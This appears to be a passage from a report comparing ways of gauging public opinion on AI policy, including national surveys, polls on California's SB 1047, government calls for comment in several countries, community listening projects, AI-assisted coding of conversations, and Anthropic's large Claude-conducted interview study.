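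Anthropic reports a national margin of error of ±0.6 points, while the formula for a simple random sample gives ±0.43. Weighting probably accounts for the difference. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, so answers from small states must be weighted much less than answers from California. A simple random sample of about 27,000 people would have the same ±0.6 margin. The design allows comparisons between states, though Wyoming's margin is still ±9.1 points.

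Unlike Anthropic's 81,000 interviews with users of its chatbot Claude, the survey reached people who don't use AI, but it did not reach people who are offline. Anthropic defines the survey's population as internet users but weights the results to match all US residents, which assumes that people offline think like people online who share their age, education and other traits. Fraud is another concern. Langer says YouGov had to disown a 2024 survey on British churchgoing because it had not properly applied its anti-fraud checks. YouGov says its tools have improved since.

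Anthropic, the sponsor, has an obvious interest in the subject because it sells AI, and it presents the results alongside its own proposals for regulation, including mandatory safety tests. The 15 percent figure is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe. The 71 percent figure suits Anthropic better, but it can't show support for any particular law, because many of those respondents may want only light regulation. When YouGov asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight specific areas, only privacy (56 percent) and child safety (52 percent) drew majorities for more than a minimal role.

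### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, runs Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey of about 1,000 people per round. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In one result, 58 percent trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project calls its participants a "representative sample of the globe" and describes the rounds as deliberation.

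The project's own Evan Hadfield has tested the first label. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, scores a sample from 0 to 1 by how closely its mix of people matches the world's. The score is 1 − ½Σ|*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, where *p*ᵢ is a group's share of the sample and *q*ᵢ its share of the population. A score of 0.6 means that 40 percent of the sample would have to come from other groups for the two to match. Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues averaged:

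| Groups compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country, gender and age combined | 0.34 |

The score in the bottom row is low partly because there are 2,699 such combined groups, so even a perfectly chosen sample of 1,000 could score only 0.79. Global Dialogues still scores less than half of what is possible. Hadfield calculates that an average round of 1,075 people, once weighted to correct for this shortfall, is as precise as a random sample of 189. The margin of error is therefore about ±7 points instead of ±3. Weighting also cannot make up for groups with no respondents.

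Surveying more people wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, has averaged about 57,600 people per wave but scores only 0.20 on the combined groups because it covers fewer countries. Its results are far more precise for the countries it covers.

The term "representative" is accurate for gender and roughly accurate for continents, but not for finer groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which covers the eighth round, on sharing the wealth from AI, is more careful about this. It says that the round was not a nationally representative poll, and that its 1,041 participants were recruited through Prolific and 67 percent of them were under 35.

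The "deliberative" label also overstates how much participants deliberate. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, they spend 15 to 60 minutes in a session on Remesh, an online discussion platform, where they write answers in their own words and vote on other people's. Participants did more in an earlier project on the same platform, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). They first learned about the issue and then took part in a structured text discussion.

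By having people vote on other people's reasons, researchers can learn things they would not learn from a questionnaire. In the eighth round, 52 percent preferred guaranteed jobs and 39 percent guaranteed income. Participants were sharply divided over the argument that a guaranteed income would make people idle, but many on both sides valued purpose and security. Nobody had to answer an objection or weigh the evidence with others, so the format is closer to opinion mapping with a questionnaire attached than to a citizens' assembly.

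### Comparing countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from spring 2025. On average, 54 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The share was 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, but 39 percent in Great Britain and 31 percent in the United States.

These gaps are too large to be sampling error, but they may not all be differences of opinion. Translators may not find an exact equivalent for a word like "responsibly", and even small changes in English wording matter. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans that same spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44 percent said they did. The two surveys also used different samples, so wording may explain only part of the 13-point difference. The kinds of people who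 respond also vary by country. Stanford HAI warns that in another international survey, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticizes AI projects, including the Collective Intelligence Project, for assuming that surveys can capture cultural context.

People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with any survey statement, but this can't fully explain Asian optimism about AI. Chinese and Indonesian respondents to the Ipsos survey were the most excited about AI, yet fewer than half said it made them nervous. If they simply agreed with everything, they would have reported high nervousness too. The broad contrast between Southeast Asia and the English-speaking countries is probably real, though ranking countries that are only a few points apart would mean little.

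### Six polls on one bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. While legislators debated it, both sides published polls. The American Prospect reported support ranging from 28 percent, in a poll promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce, to 77 percent, in one commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill.

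The Chamber's figure came from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). Respondents first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill could mean fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" and might drive jobs out of California. They read no argument in its favor. The American Prospect noted that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million to train a model. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill.

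The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, ran several rival polls. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59 percent support for the bill in July. Respondents read about safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and then arguments from both sides. AIPI (2024) worded the opponents' case as a claim that supporters were fearmongering and that the bill would create needless red tape.

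In September, AIPI wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent favored the bill.

| Poll, 2024 | Arguments shown | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Both sides, wording agreed jointly | 62% | 25% |

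With about 1,000 respondents in the August and September polls, sampling error can't explain a 34-point gap. Wording is the most likely cause, though the polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer options. Randomly assigning the two wordings to people in the same sample would isolate the effect of wording.

The joint poll is the best guide to what Californians thought, since neither side could bias the wording alone. But the supporters' lead was narrower in its later questions. Respondents sided with them by 54 to 28 percent after reading more detailed arguments, and by 48 to 33 percent after reading lists of prominent backers and critics.

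### Quick answers and hard choices

Question wording most affects people who don't have a settled view. In a 2025 survey across all 50 US states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41 percent of respondents expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, 27 percent expected it to go too far, and about a third weren't sure.

People who do pick an answer may have formed it on the spot. In the eighth round of Global Dialogues, participants were asked what their community should get if AI automated many jobs. 57 percent chose free public services, the most popular option, and 10 percent chose cash, the least popular. Yet 67 percent of the same participants chose cash when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them. But participants may also have answered two unfamiliar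 questions separately, without noticing a tension that an interviewer could have asked them about.

Many surveys let people ask for everything at once, which is another common complaint about them, but researchers can force a choice, as OpenAI did by asking people to rank a model's answers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features.

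Answers to a forced choice still depend on how researchers describe the options. In an Ipsos survey for Google, also in the AI Index, 58 percent prioritized advancing science and medicine through AI innovation, while 41 percent prioritized protecting industries through regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents weighed innovation against "people's safety", which is easier to support than protecting industries. India was one of the few countries to favor regulation in the Google survey, but it had one of the weakest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

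The county could use the same technique to ask residents to choose between a system that pays claims in five days but wrongly flags 40 people a month, and one that takes ten days but wrongly flags ten. Their answers would show how they weigh speed against false suspicion, which they couldn't show by saying whether they "support AI".

The survey still wouldn't let residents hear from one another. Someone who chose faster payment would never meet a claimant whom the software had wrongly flagged, and nobody could propose a third system. Field Reid and colleagues describe survey participants as having little agency. The county also can't assume that better-informed residents would be more favorable to AI. In a British survey that Field Reid and colleagues cite, people with degrees who felt well informed about technology were less likely to see using AI to decide eligibility as beneficial.

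### Why surveys remain necessary

Of the methods compared in this report, only surveys measure how common a view is. Even a deliberative poll relies on a survey to do this. Without survey data, officials may assume that the most vocal group is the largest. Surveys also work well alongside other methods. For example, researchers in Switzerland have paired one with a citizens' assembly on AI.

Unlike companies that survey whole countries, the county already holds a nearly complete list of the people its software would affect most. If it drew claimants from that list at random and 400 replied, the margin of error would be about ±5 percentage points, compared with ±15.5 for 40 claimants in a general survey. The county would have to follow up with people who didn't reply and credibly promise that no answer could affect anyone's benefits.

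## Open government calls for comment on AI policy

An open call for comment lets anyone respond, including people a random sample of claimants would miss, such as the vendor of the county's software, the caseworkers' union and the legal aid lawyer who has handled dozens of appeals. Because respondents select themselves, the submissions can't show how common any view is.

### From notice to response

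A call usually starts with a draft policy, a discussion paper or a list of questions. After the deadline, officials sort the comments, often publish them, and then issue the policy, sometimes with a summary of the comments.

Officials' duties to commenters depend on the law. In the United States, agencies that write binding rules must generally invite comments and consider them before finishing the rule (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). But that duty doesn't cover requests for information, which gather ideas for a report or strategy, and many calls for comment on AI are of this kind. In the UK, Parliament gave ministers nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

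Officials who must consider a comment don't have to follow it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A detailed reply to an objection may therefore reflect good legal advice more than the objection's influence on the rule.

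### Three national calls compared

Aaronson and Moreno asked five questions about each of their three consultations:

- How and when did the government reach out to the public?
- What background material did it provide?
- Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of people?
- Who took part?
- Did it give evidence that it used the comments?

Australia consulted on a discussion paper about responsible AI. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comment on AI models that let anyone download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Colombia's science ministry asked for comment on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

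| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June 1–August 4, 2023 | February 20–March 27, 2024 | January 29–February 6, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Submissions classified | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1.4% |
| Firms or private sector | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 57.5% |
| Nonprofits | 14% | 5% | 4% |

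Colombia's 1.4 percent represents one person and isn't really comparable with the other two figures. The country's form asked people for their sector and expertise, so a professor who replied in a personal capacity would probably count as academia. Aaronson and Moreno found it hard to tell which comments came from organizations. Still, Colombia's call mostly reached experts, since almost 80 percent of respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation.

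None of the governments made it easy for a newcomer to reply. Colombia released its draft two days before the call opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The NTIA posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia made the most effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people. Its call also overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, a program that had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment.

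They looked for evidence of listening in whether officials reported what people had told them and showed what changed as a result. They added two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", to the IAP2 spectrum and concluded that all three governments had acknowledged comments but none had been responsive.

The American and Colombian cases support that verdict. Six days before the US comment period closed, the head of the NTIA said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". The agency's final report mentioned the call for comment but didn't show how comments had influenced the report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the comment deadline and said that comments had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked. When they asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had incorporated relevant contributions.

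The verdict seems too harsh on Australia. In its interim response, the government matched public concerns to planned measures and replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also linked a new temporary expert group on AI safeguards to comments asking for specialized oversight. Aaronson and Moreno could only detect influence that officials had written down, so they may have missed some in the other two countries. But commenters can't see undocumented influence either, so it gives them little reason to trust the process.

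On average across OECD member countries, only 32 percent of people think their government would be likely to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to OECD data cited by Aaronson and Moreno. Slightly more than one in three think it would change a policy in response to majority opinion. Both figures had fallen since 2021, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. The survey covered consultations in general, not just those on AI. Adopting the public's view is also a demanding standard, since a government may have good reasons to reject what most commenters want. It would be useful to know how many people expect their government to explain those reasons.

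### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House requested comments on an AI Action Plan. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the plan aimed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessary burdens. The government didn't ask whether people agreed with those aims. Even so, NITRD, the federal office that ran the call, published 10,068 responses.

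Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a Google language model to sort the responses. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". This last label is misleading because it covers governments, trade associations and the bank JPMorgan Chase as well as individuals and charities. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, counted more than 9,000 individuals and 755 organizations. Carvão and colleagues call the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, but they can't be representative because nobody sampled the respondents.

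The model also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. The filter made some sense for researchers looking for policy proposals, but an official who used it would exclude people who reject AI outright, even though that is a position on AI policy. The filter was also inconsistent, because the model kept 463 other responses that had no detailed recommendations and mostly expressed deep distrust of AI.

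The White House published its plan in July 2025. The IAPP found that the plan took up several common requests from organizations, such as AI education, more energy for data centers and cooperation between government and industry. The plan didn't mention copyright, which nearly all individual commenters had raised. It also included no privacy law or clear limits on high-risk uses, though many organizations had requested both. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare the topics in the comments with those in the plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns.

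These comparisons measure how closely the plan resembles the comments, which doesn't establish that the comments influenced it. Companies may have got what they asked for because the administration already agreed with them. The plan also gave priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few organizations had mentioned, so part of the plan came from the administration's own agenda.

### Canada's consultation and its AI-written summary

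Canada's innovation department, ISED, held a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy in October 2025. More than 11,300 respondents, 83 percent of whom replied as individuals, gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) gives limited detail about the respondents because most skipped the questions about themselves. Only 3,146 gave their age group, and fewer than 4 percent of those were under 25. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 percent worked in technology.

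ISED used AI for much of the analysis, in three steps:

1. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes.
2. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and required the system to categorize at least 90 percent of answers successfully.
3. The system wrote summaries, and ISED paraphrased or copied parts of them into its published report.

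ISED estimates that this saved months. A 90 percent success rate could still leave as many as 6,460 answers in the wrong category. Scattered errors would hardly matter, but if the models repeatedly misclassified one unusual view, the report could omit it. ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to improve the search for minority opinions. ISED did not explain how it measured success, according to *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an analysis by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

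BetaKit also complained that the report used phrases such as "strongly emphasized" without giving numbers. BetaKit's own keyword count found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 percent. This measure is crude because an entry that called privacy fears exaggerated would probably count toward harms, and because ISED's questions contained words like "investment" and "risks", which people tend to repeat in their answers.

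For another part of the summary, ISED used AI to summarize 32 reports by a task force of 28 experts, and it published the reports in full. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, had two chatbots summarize the same reports and list the disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. Geist found that the government's version largely dropped this dispute and presented trust as a goal everyone shared.

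Geist compared one set of machine summaries with another, so the test can't show whether the models or the officials played down the dispute. It does show that the instructions affect what a model reports. A model told to list common themes will tend to find agreement, so officials should also ask it for disagreements and check both lists against the original answers. ISED made such checks possible by publishing the public's answers as well. Aaronson and Moreno had left Canada out of their comparison partly because it did not publish comments.

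Some civil society groups refused to take part. In an open letter, 275 signatories objected to the short deadline and, BetaKit reports, to a task force that seemed to favour industry. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that the task force's reports, originally due within about a month, appeared only in February 2026, while the public got no extension.

In January 2026, 160 groups launched a rival People's Consultation on AI, according to ICLMG (2026), a civil liberties coalition that took part. It ran until March 23 and offered guides for people with different levels of knowledge and for communities holding their own discussions. *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (Future of Good, 2026) reports that the organizers sent the government 65 submissions. In one, the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association called for mandatory equity and human rights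 assessments of AI in the public sector.

The 65 submissions are few compared with the 11,300 respondents, but some came from whole groups. Marita (2026), who contributed to one, counted 12 local "micro-consultations" among them. In the organizers' covering letter, Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab, a research center in Toronto, explained that these people had stayed out of the official process partly in protest and partly because they lacked the capacity to respond in time, neither of which the official totals can show.

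The Canadian government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (ISED) in June 2026. The minister wrote in it that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions". Commenters could check that claim more easily if the government published a list matching proposals to decisions, as Australia did in its response.

### A consultation that changed a government's position

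The British consultation on copyright shows that a government can change course after an open call. From December 2024 to February 2025, the government asked whether AI developers should be free to train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which was its preferred option. It received 11,520 responses, about 10,000 of them through its online portal. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that 88 percent of online respondents wanted developers to obtain licenses in all cases, 7 percent wanted no change, and 3 percent backed the government's option.

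In March 2026 the government dropped that option as its preference, citing "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and changes in AI and abroad (Museums Association, *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training*, 2026). Creators had also campaigned against the plan outside the consultation, so nobody can separate the effect of the submissions from that of the campaign. But this is stronger evidence of uptake than anything in the American or Colombian cases, because the government reversed a stated position and named the comments as a reason.

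The 88 percent figure does not measure British opinion. The government noted that the result partly reflected the large response from creators, according to *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Respondents from the technology sector favored the options that most others rejected.

A small difference in motivation can produce a lopsided count. Suppose 100,000 adults live in the county, and 60 percent mildly support AI screening while 40 percent strongly oppose it. If one in 1,000 supporters and one in 100 opponents submit a comment, the county receives 60 comments in favor and 400 against. Opponents write 87 percent of the comments, even though most adults in the county support screening. Keeping the call open longer would bring in more comments without correcting the imbalance.

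### What submissions are good for

Comments are more useful for their content than for their number. Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. This is evidence against the fear that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies can also lobby and testify. A comment with more citations isn't necessarily right. The study also left out 10,452 short comments, most of them from individuals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary commenters.

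*DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US rules, gives a better idea of what different commenters contribute. Industry focused on economic effects in 63 percent of its comments, and labor unions focused on safety in 39 percent of theirs. Individuals' comments were spread more widely across topics, but nearly one in ten was technical. A random sample of 1,000 residents might well include nobody able to write a technical comment.

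Mass campaigns seem to achieve less. Tran and colleagues excluded identical and nearly identical comments because earlier research had found that such comments had little measurable influence on final rules. If officials judge comments by their content, additional copies of a letter show only that people care about the issue.

Open calls are weakest at handling conflicts of values. In the American responses, Carvão and colleagues found that many companies wanted a single federal policy to override state AI laws, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. Neither side had to answer the other or say what it would give up, and the officials who chose between them did not have to publish a rule for choosing.

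The county could correct some of this by publishing every argument it received, along with what it changed in response to each one, or why it changed nothing. It should not report the percentages for and against. If the legal aid lawyer's submission exposes a real fault in the software, the county should fix it, even if 400 other submissions don't mention it.

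## Interviews, listening sessions and community dialogue

Few claimants who lose two weeks of payments will write to the county about it, however long a call for comment stays open. Somebody has to invite them and ask what happened. The county then has to turn hours of conversation into findings that an official can use, without losing what people meant.

### From conversation to findings

Cortico, an American nonprofit that works with the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, has published its method for doing this. If the county used it to learn about AI screening, the project would run roughly like this:

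1. Organizers invite claimants through people they already trust, such as the staff of a food bank, and ask for their consent to a recording.
2. They write a prompt that calls for an experience, such as "Tell us about a time when a payment came late." Asking "Do you support AI?" would get them opinions instead.
3. A facilitator leads a small group. Cortico (2021) tells facilitators to encourage personal stories, keep the focus local and accept silence as a form of participation. They should tell a story of their own only for a specific purpose, such as showing how openly people can speak.
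4. Software records and transcribes the conversation, and Cortico's *A new kind of community conversation* explains that participants get the recording and transcript back.
5. Listeners mark the passages that matter and give each one a short label, called a code. They combine the codes into a shared list, or codebook, and use it to tag passages from every conversation. As Cortico's *What is Sensemaking?* describes it, themes emerge from codes that recur.
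6. Organizers show the themes to participants and ask what they got wrong.
7. They deliver the themes to the decision-maker, often with audio clips so that officials hear the speakers themselves.

The coding step leaves the most room for judgment. If a claimant says that a letter went to an old address and arrived after the appeal deadline, one listener might code this as "wrong address" and another as "short deadlines". The first code suggests a problem with the county's records, and the second a problem with its rules. A team that wrote its codebook in advance, with fraud in mind, might have no code for the story.

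Cortico invites participants and other community members to do the coding because it believes they understand the context better than an outside analyst. In a Boston project, community leaders chose the main themes, which included exclusion from the city's life and the quality of public services, according to the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Checking in on realtalk@Boston, one year in*. But *Sensemaking*, a 2023 MIT thesis, describes a campus project whose participants had no part in the analysis until its author invited them back to interpret their own conversation.

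### Choosing a police chief in Madison

Cortico's findings informed an official decision in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2020, though it was about policing, not AI. A five-member commission was choosing a new police chief in a city where police use of force had damaged trust. According to Zaleski's *Better democracy through technology*, the commissioners wanted to hear from people beyond the regulars at public meetings. Facilitators asked small, mixed groups whether they trusted or feared the police, and how they had seen officers treat children.

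The project drew on seven conversations with 48 residents. Cortico's *City of Madison Police and Fire Commission* reports that analysts turned themes from these conversations into suggested interview questions, and that the commission asked the four finalists several of them. The commission confirmed this in its own statement. It recorded that part of the interviews for the public, and a commissioner asked every candidate the same questions. Another question came from an online survey with 725 responses.

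This is good evidence that the input was used, because the body that made the decision documented it. But the input shaped only the questions, and the statement doesn't show that the answers determined who got the job. The commission had also held two virtual town halls and taken part in call-in radio programs, one of them in Spanish, so its members might have thought of similar questions anyway. Still, conversations with 48 people supplied more of the questions than 725 survey responses did. Survey percentages rarely suggest a question to ask a candidate in the way that a story about an officer and a frightened teenager does.

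### When AI suggests the codes

Human analysts can take months to check and code a large set of conversations, according to the MIT Media Lab. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *AI-Assisted Sensemaking* set out to reduce that time and make coding more consistent between analysts. Cortico now has a tool that suggests tags from a team's own codebook and explains each suggestion, while people make the final choice (Cortico's *What does AI assisted sensemaking actually mean in practice* calls it a "co-pilot").

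Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether people really keep control. They took 200 passages from conversations that Cortico and New York City's health department had organized about Covid vaccines. Five paid online workers coded each passage with a codebook of 20 labels. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them.

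| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per passage | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Passages labeled as "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

Workers who saw the suggestions took longer, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident and described the community differently. Without suggestions, wanting to base decisions on data was the least common personal motive for vaccination, but with plain-text suggestions it tied for second most common.

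The experiment can't show which version was right, since people coding alone also disagreed with one another. But it shows that agreement between coders is a poor sign of quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. The workers had no connection to the community, and people who know it might resist the suggestions more. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), researchers regularly changed, deleted and rejected what the AI proposed, but the study examined how they worked, not how far the AI had shifted their conclusions. The county could check for this influence with little extra work by having people code a sample of passages before they see any suggestions.

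### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

One-to-one interviews take even more labor, because every conversation needs an interviewer. Anthropic has tried using its own model, Claude, as the interviewer. In a first test with 1,250 professionals, Claude drafted the questions, staff edited them, and Claude then conducted text interviews lasting 10 to 15 minutes (Anthropic, 2025). On December 4, 2025, the company opened a new interview to Claude users for a week, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

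Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the results. Everyone answered the same core questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and Claude wrote follow-up questions based on each answer. Software built on Claude then sorted the answers, giving each person one main hope and any number of concerns. These were the most common:

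| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Weaker thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Gaps in law and oversight | 14.7% |
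| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

The follow-up questions brought out answers that checkbox questions would have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, then talked about their families when Claude asked what that would make possible. One office worker in Colombia had used the time saved to cook with their mother. Hopes and fears also tended to occur together. People who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it.

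The percentages are less informative than the stories because they depend heavily on the question and the coding. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, 48 percent put curing disease among their top three hopes from a list of 17. In the interviews, only 9.4 percent of people were counted as hoping mainly for benefits to society as a whole, including cures. The two groups differed, but the interviewer also asked what AI would do "for you", and the software recorded only one main hope per person. The figure for unreliability likewise rises from 27 to 37 percent if it includes everyone who discussed the problem anywhere in the interview.

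### One company's users, interviewer and coder

Every participant had a Claude account, and Anthropic acknowledges that participants had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The sample leaves out people who gave up on AI or refuse to use it, and people, such as benefit claimants, who encounter AI only when someone else's software makes a decision about them. Nearly half of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe. The finding that 67 percent viewed AI positively therefore describes only Claude users who volunteered for an interview.

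The order of the questions may also have helped, since Claude asked about hopes first, then about developments that might conflict with them. Comparisons within the sample are more reliable than the totals. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), for instance, users whose jobs were more exposed to AI worried more about losing them, and so did users who said AI had sped up their work the most.

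Having Claude conduct the interviews raises a separate problem. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Penn State researchers Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that Claude can collect qualitative data but can't do qualitative research. They object that an AI interviewer works within instructions its designers set, so it can't respond to tone or demeanor as a person would. They also say it lacks positionality, a life history that places it closer to or further from the person it is interviewing, and reflexivity, the habit of examining how one's own assumptions affect what people say and how one interprets it.

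Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt and public assistance to an interviewer with a similar background. But some people are more open when nobody is there to judge them. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 people interviewed by an AI said they felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher, though none of them had a human interview for comparison.

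The objection about fixed instructions is weaker, because Claude adapts its follow-up questions and human interviewers on large projects also work from a script. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned university students to a human or an AI interviewer, both typing in the same chat window. Across 41 interviews, the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and its students wrote about 65 percent more text. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few interviews there could still be a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. The researchers also discarded the AI's first four interviews because it repeated questions and, in one case, wrote long irrelevant passages.

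That AI was a small model running on the university's own equipment, so a stronger one might do better. But the typed format also removed the human interviewers' voices and faces, which are much of what Cotter and colleagues say an AI lacks. The experiment supports using AI to collect written answers about student life, but the county can't learn from it how a claimant would describe a false accusation of fraud to someone who had been through the same thing.

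Interviews can also change the views they record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults. Those who discussed immigration and tariffs with a chatbot gave more reasons than those who filled in a standard survey. But their opinions became slightly more polarized, perhaps because people who have just defended a view hold it a little more firmly.

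If Claude codes the interviews as well as conducting them, it can make the same mistake twice. If it takes a sarcastic answer at face value, it will ask the wrong follow-up question, and software built on the same model may then put the answer in the wrong category. Using another company's model would be only a partial check, because when Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama, the two models' labels matched each other better than either matched those of people working alone. People would still have to code a sample by hand. Outsiders can do this when a company publishes its transcripts, as Anthropic did for the 1,250 professionals.

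Participants' descriptions of their own behavior need checking too. In that first test, 65 percent said they mainly used AI to help with their work and 35 percent to do it for them. Anthropic's Claude usage records showed a nearly even split. The interviewees and the users in those records weren't the same people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their habits, but it is a reason not to treat interviews as a record of use.

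Anthropic says that the 81,000 interviews inform how it builds Claude and confirmed the importance of work already under way. It announced a follow-up study of users' wellbeing but didn't name any resulting change to the model. Anthropic has acknowledged the interviews, but this doesn't yet count as uptake by the standard applied to the government consultations.

### An hour in a village hall

Davies's conversation with the Women's Institute in September 2026 was at the other extreme, with one facilitator, 31 women and no plan to measure anything. The women, aged about 40 to 80, sat at six tables. Davies planned the hour like this:

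| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Choosing a picture that matches one's feelings about AI | 15 |
| Quiz, live demonstration and short history of AI | 10 |
| Five possible futures, from an AI bubble bursting to a revolution in health and education | 5 |
| Table discussions about the near future | 15 |
| Messages to decision-makers | 10 |

The pictures prompted the women to talk about how they were already using AI. In the quiz, most guessed that ChatGPT had appeared by 2015, although it came to public attention in November 2022. Davies then asked an AI tool aloud for a history of AI suited to the group, and a small receipt printer produced one with comparisons to baking and knitting. The women asked whether the tool would correctly interpret "WI" and how much its answer depended on the request. The printout also gave them an example of AI output that reflected assumptions about people like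 them.

Each table then discussed one topic, such as work, education or the environment, and the women raised both hopes and fears. At the end, they handed in cards with questions, policy requests and ideas.

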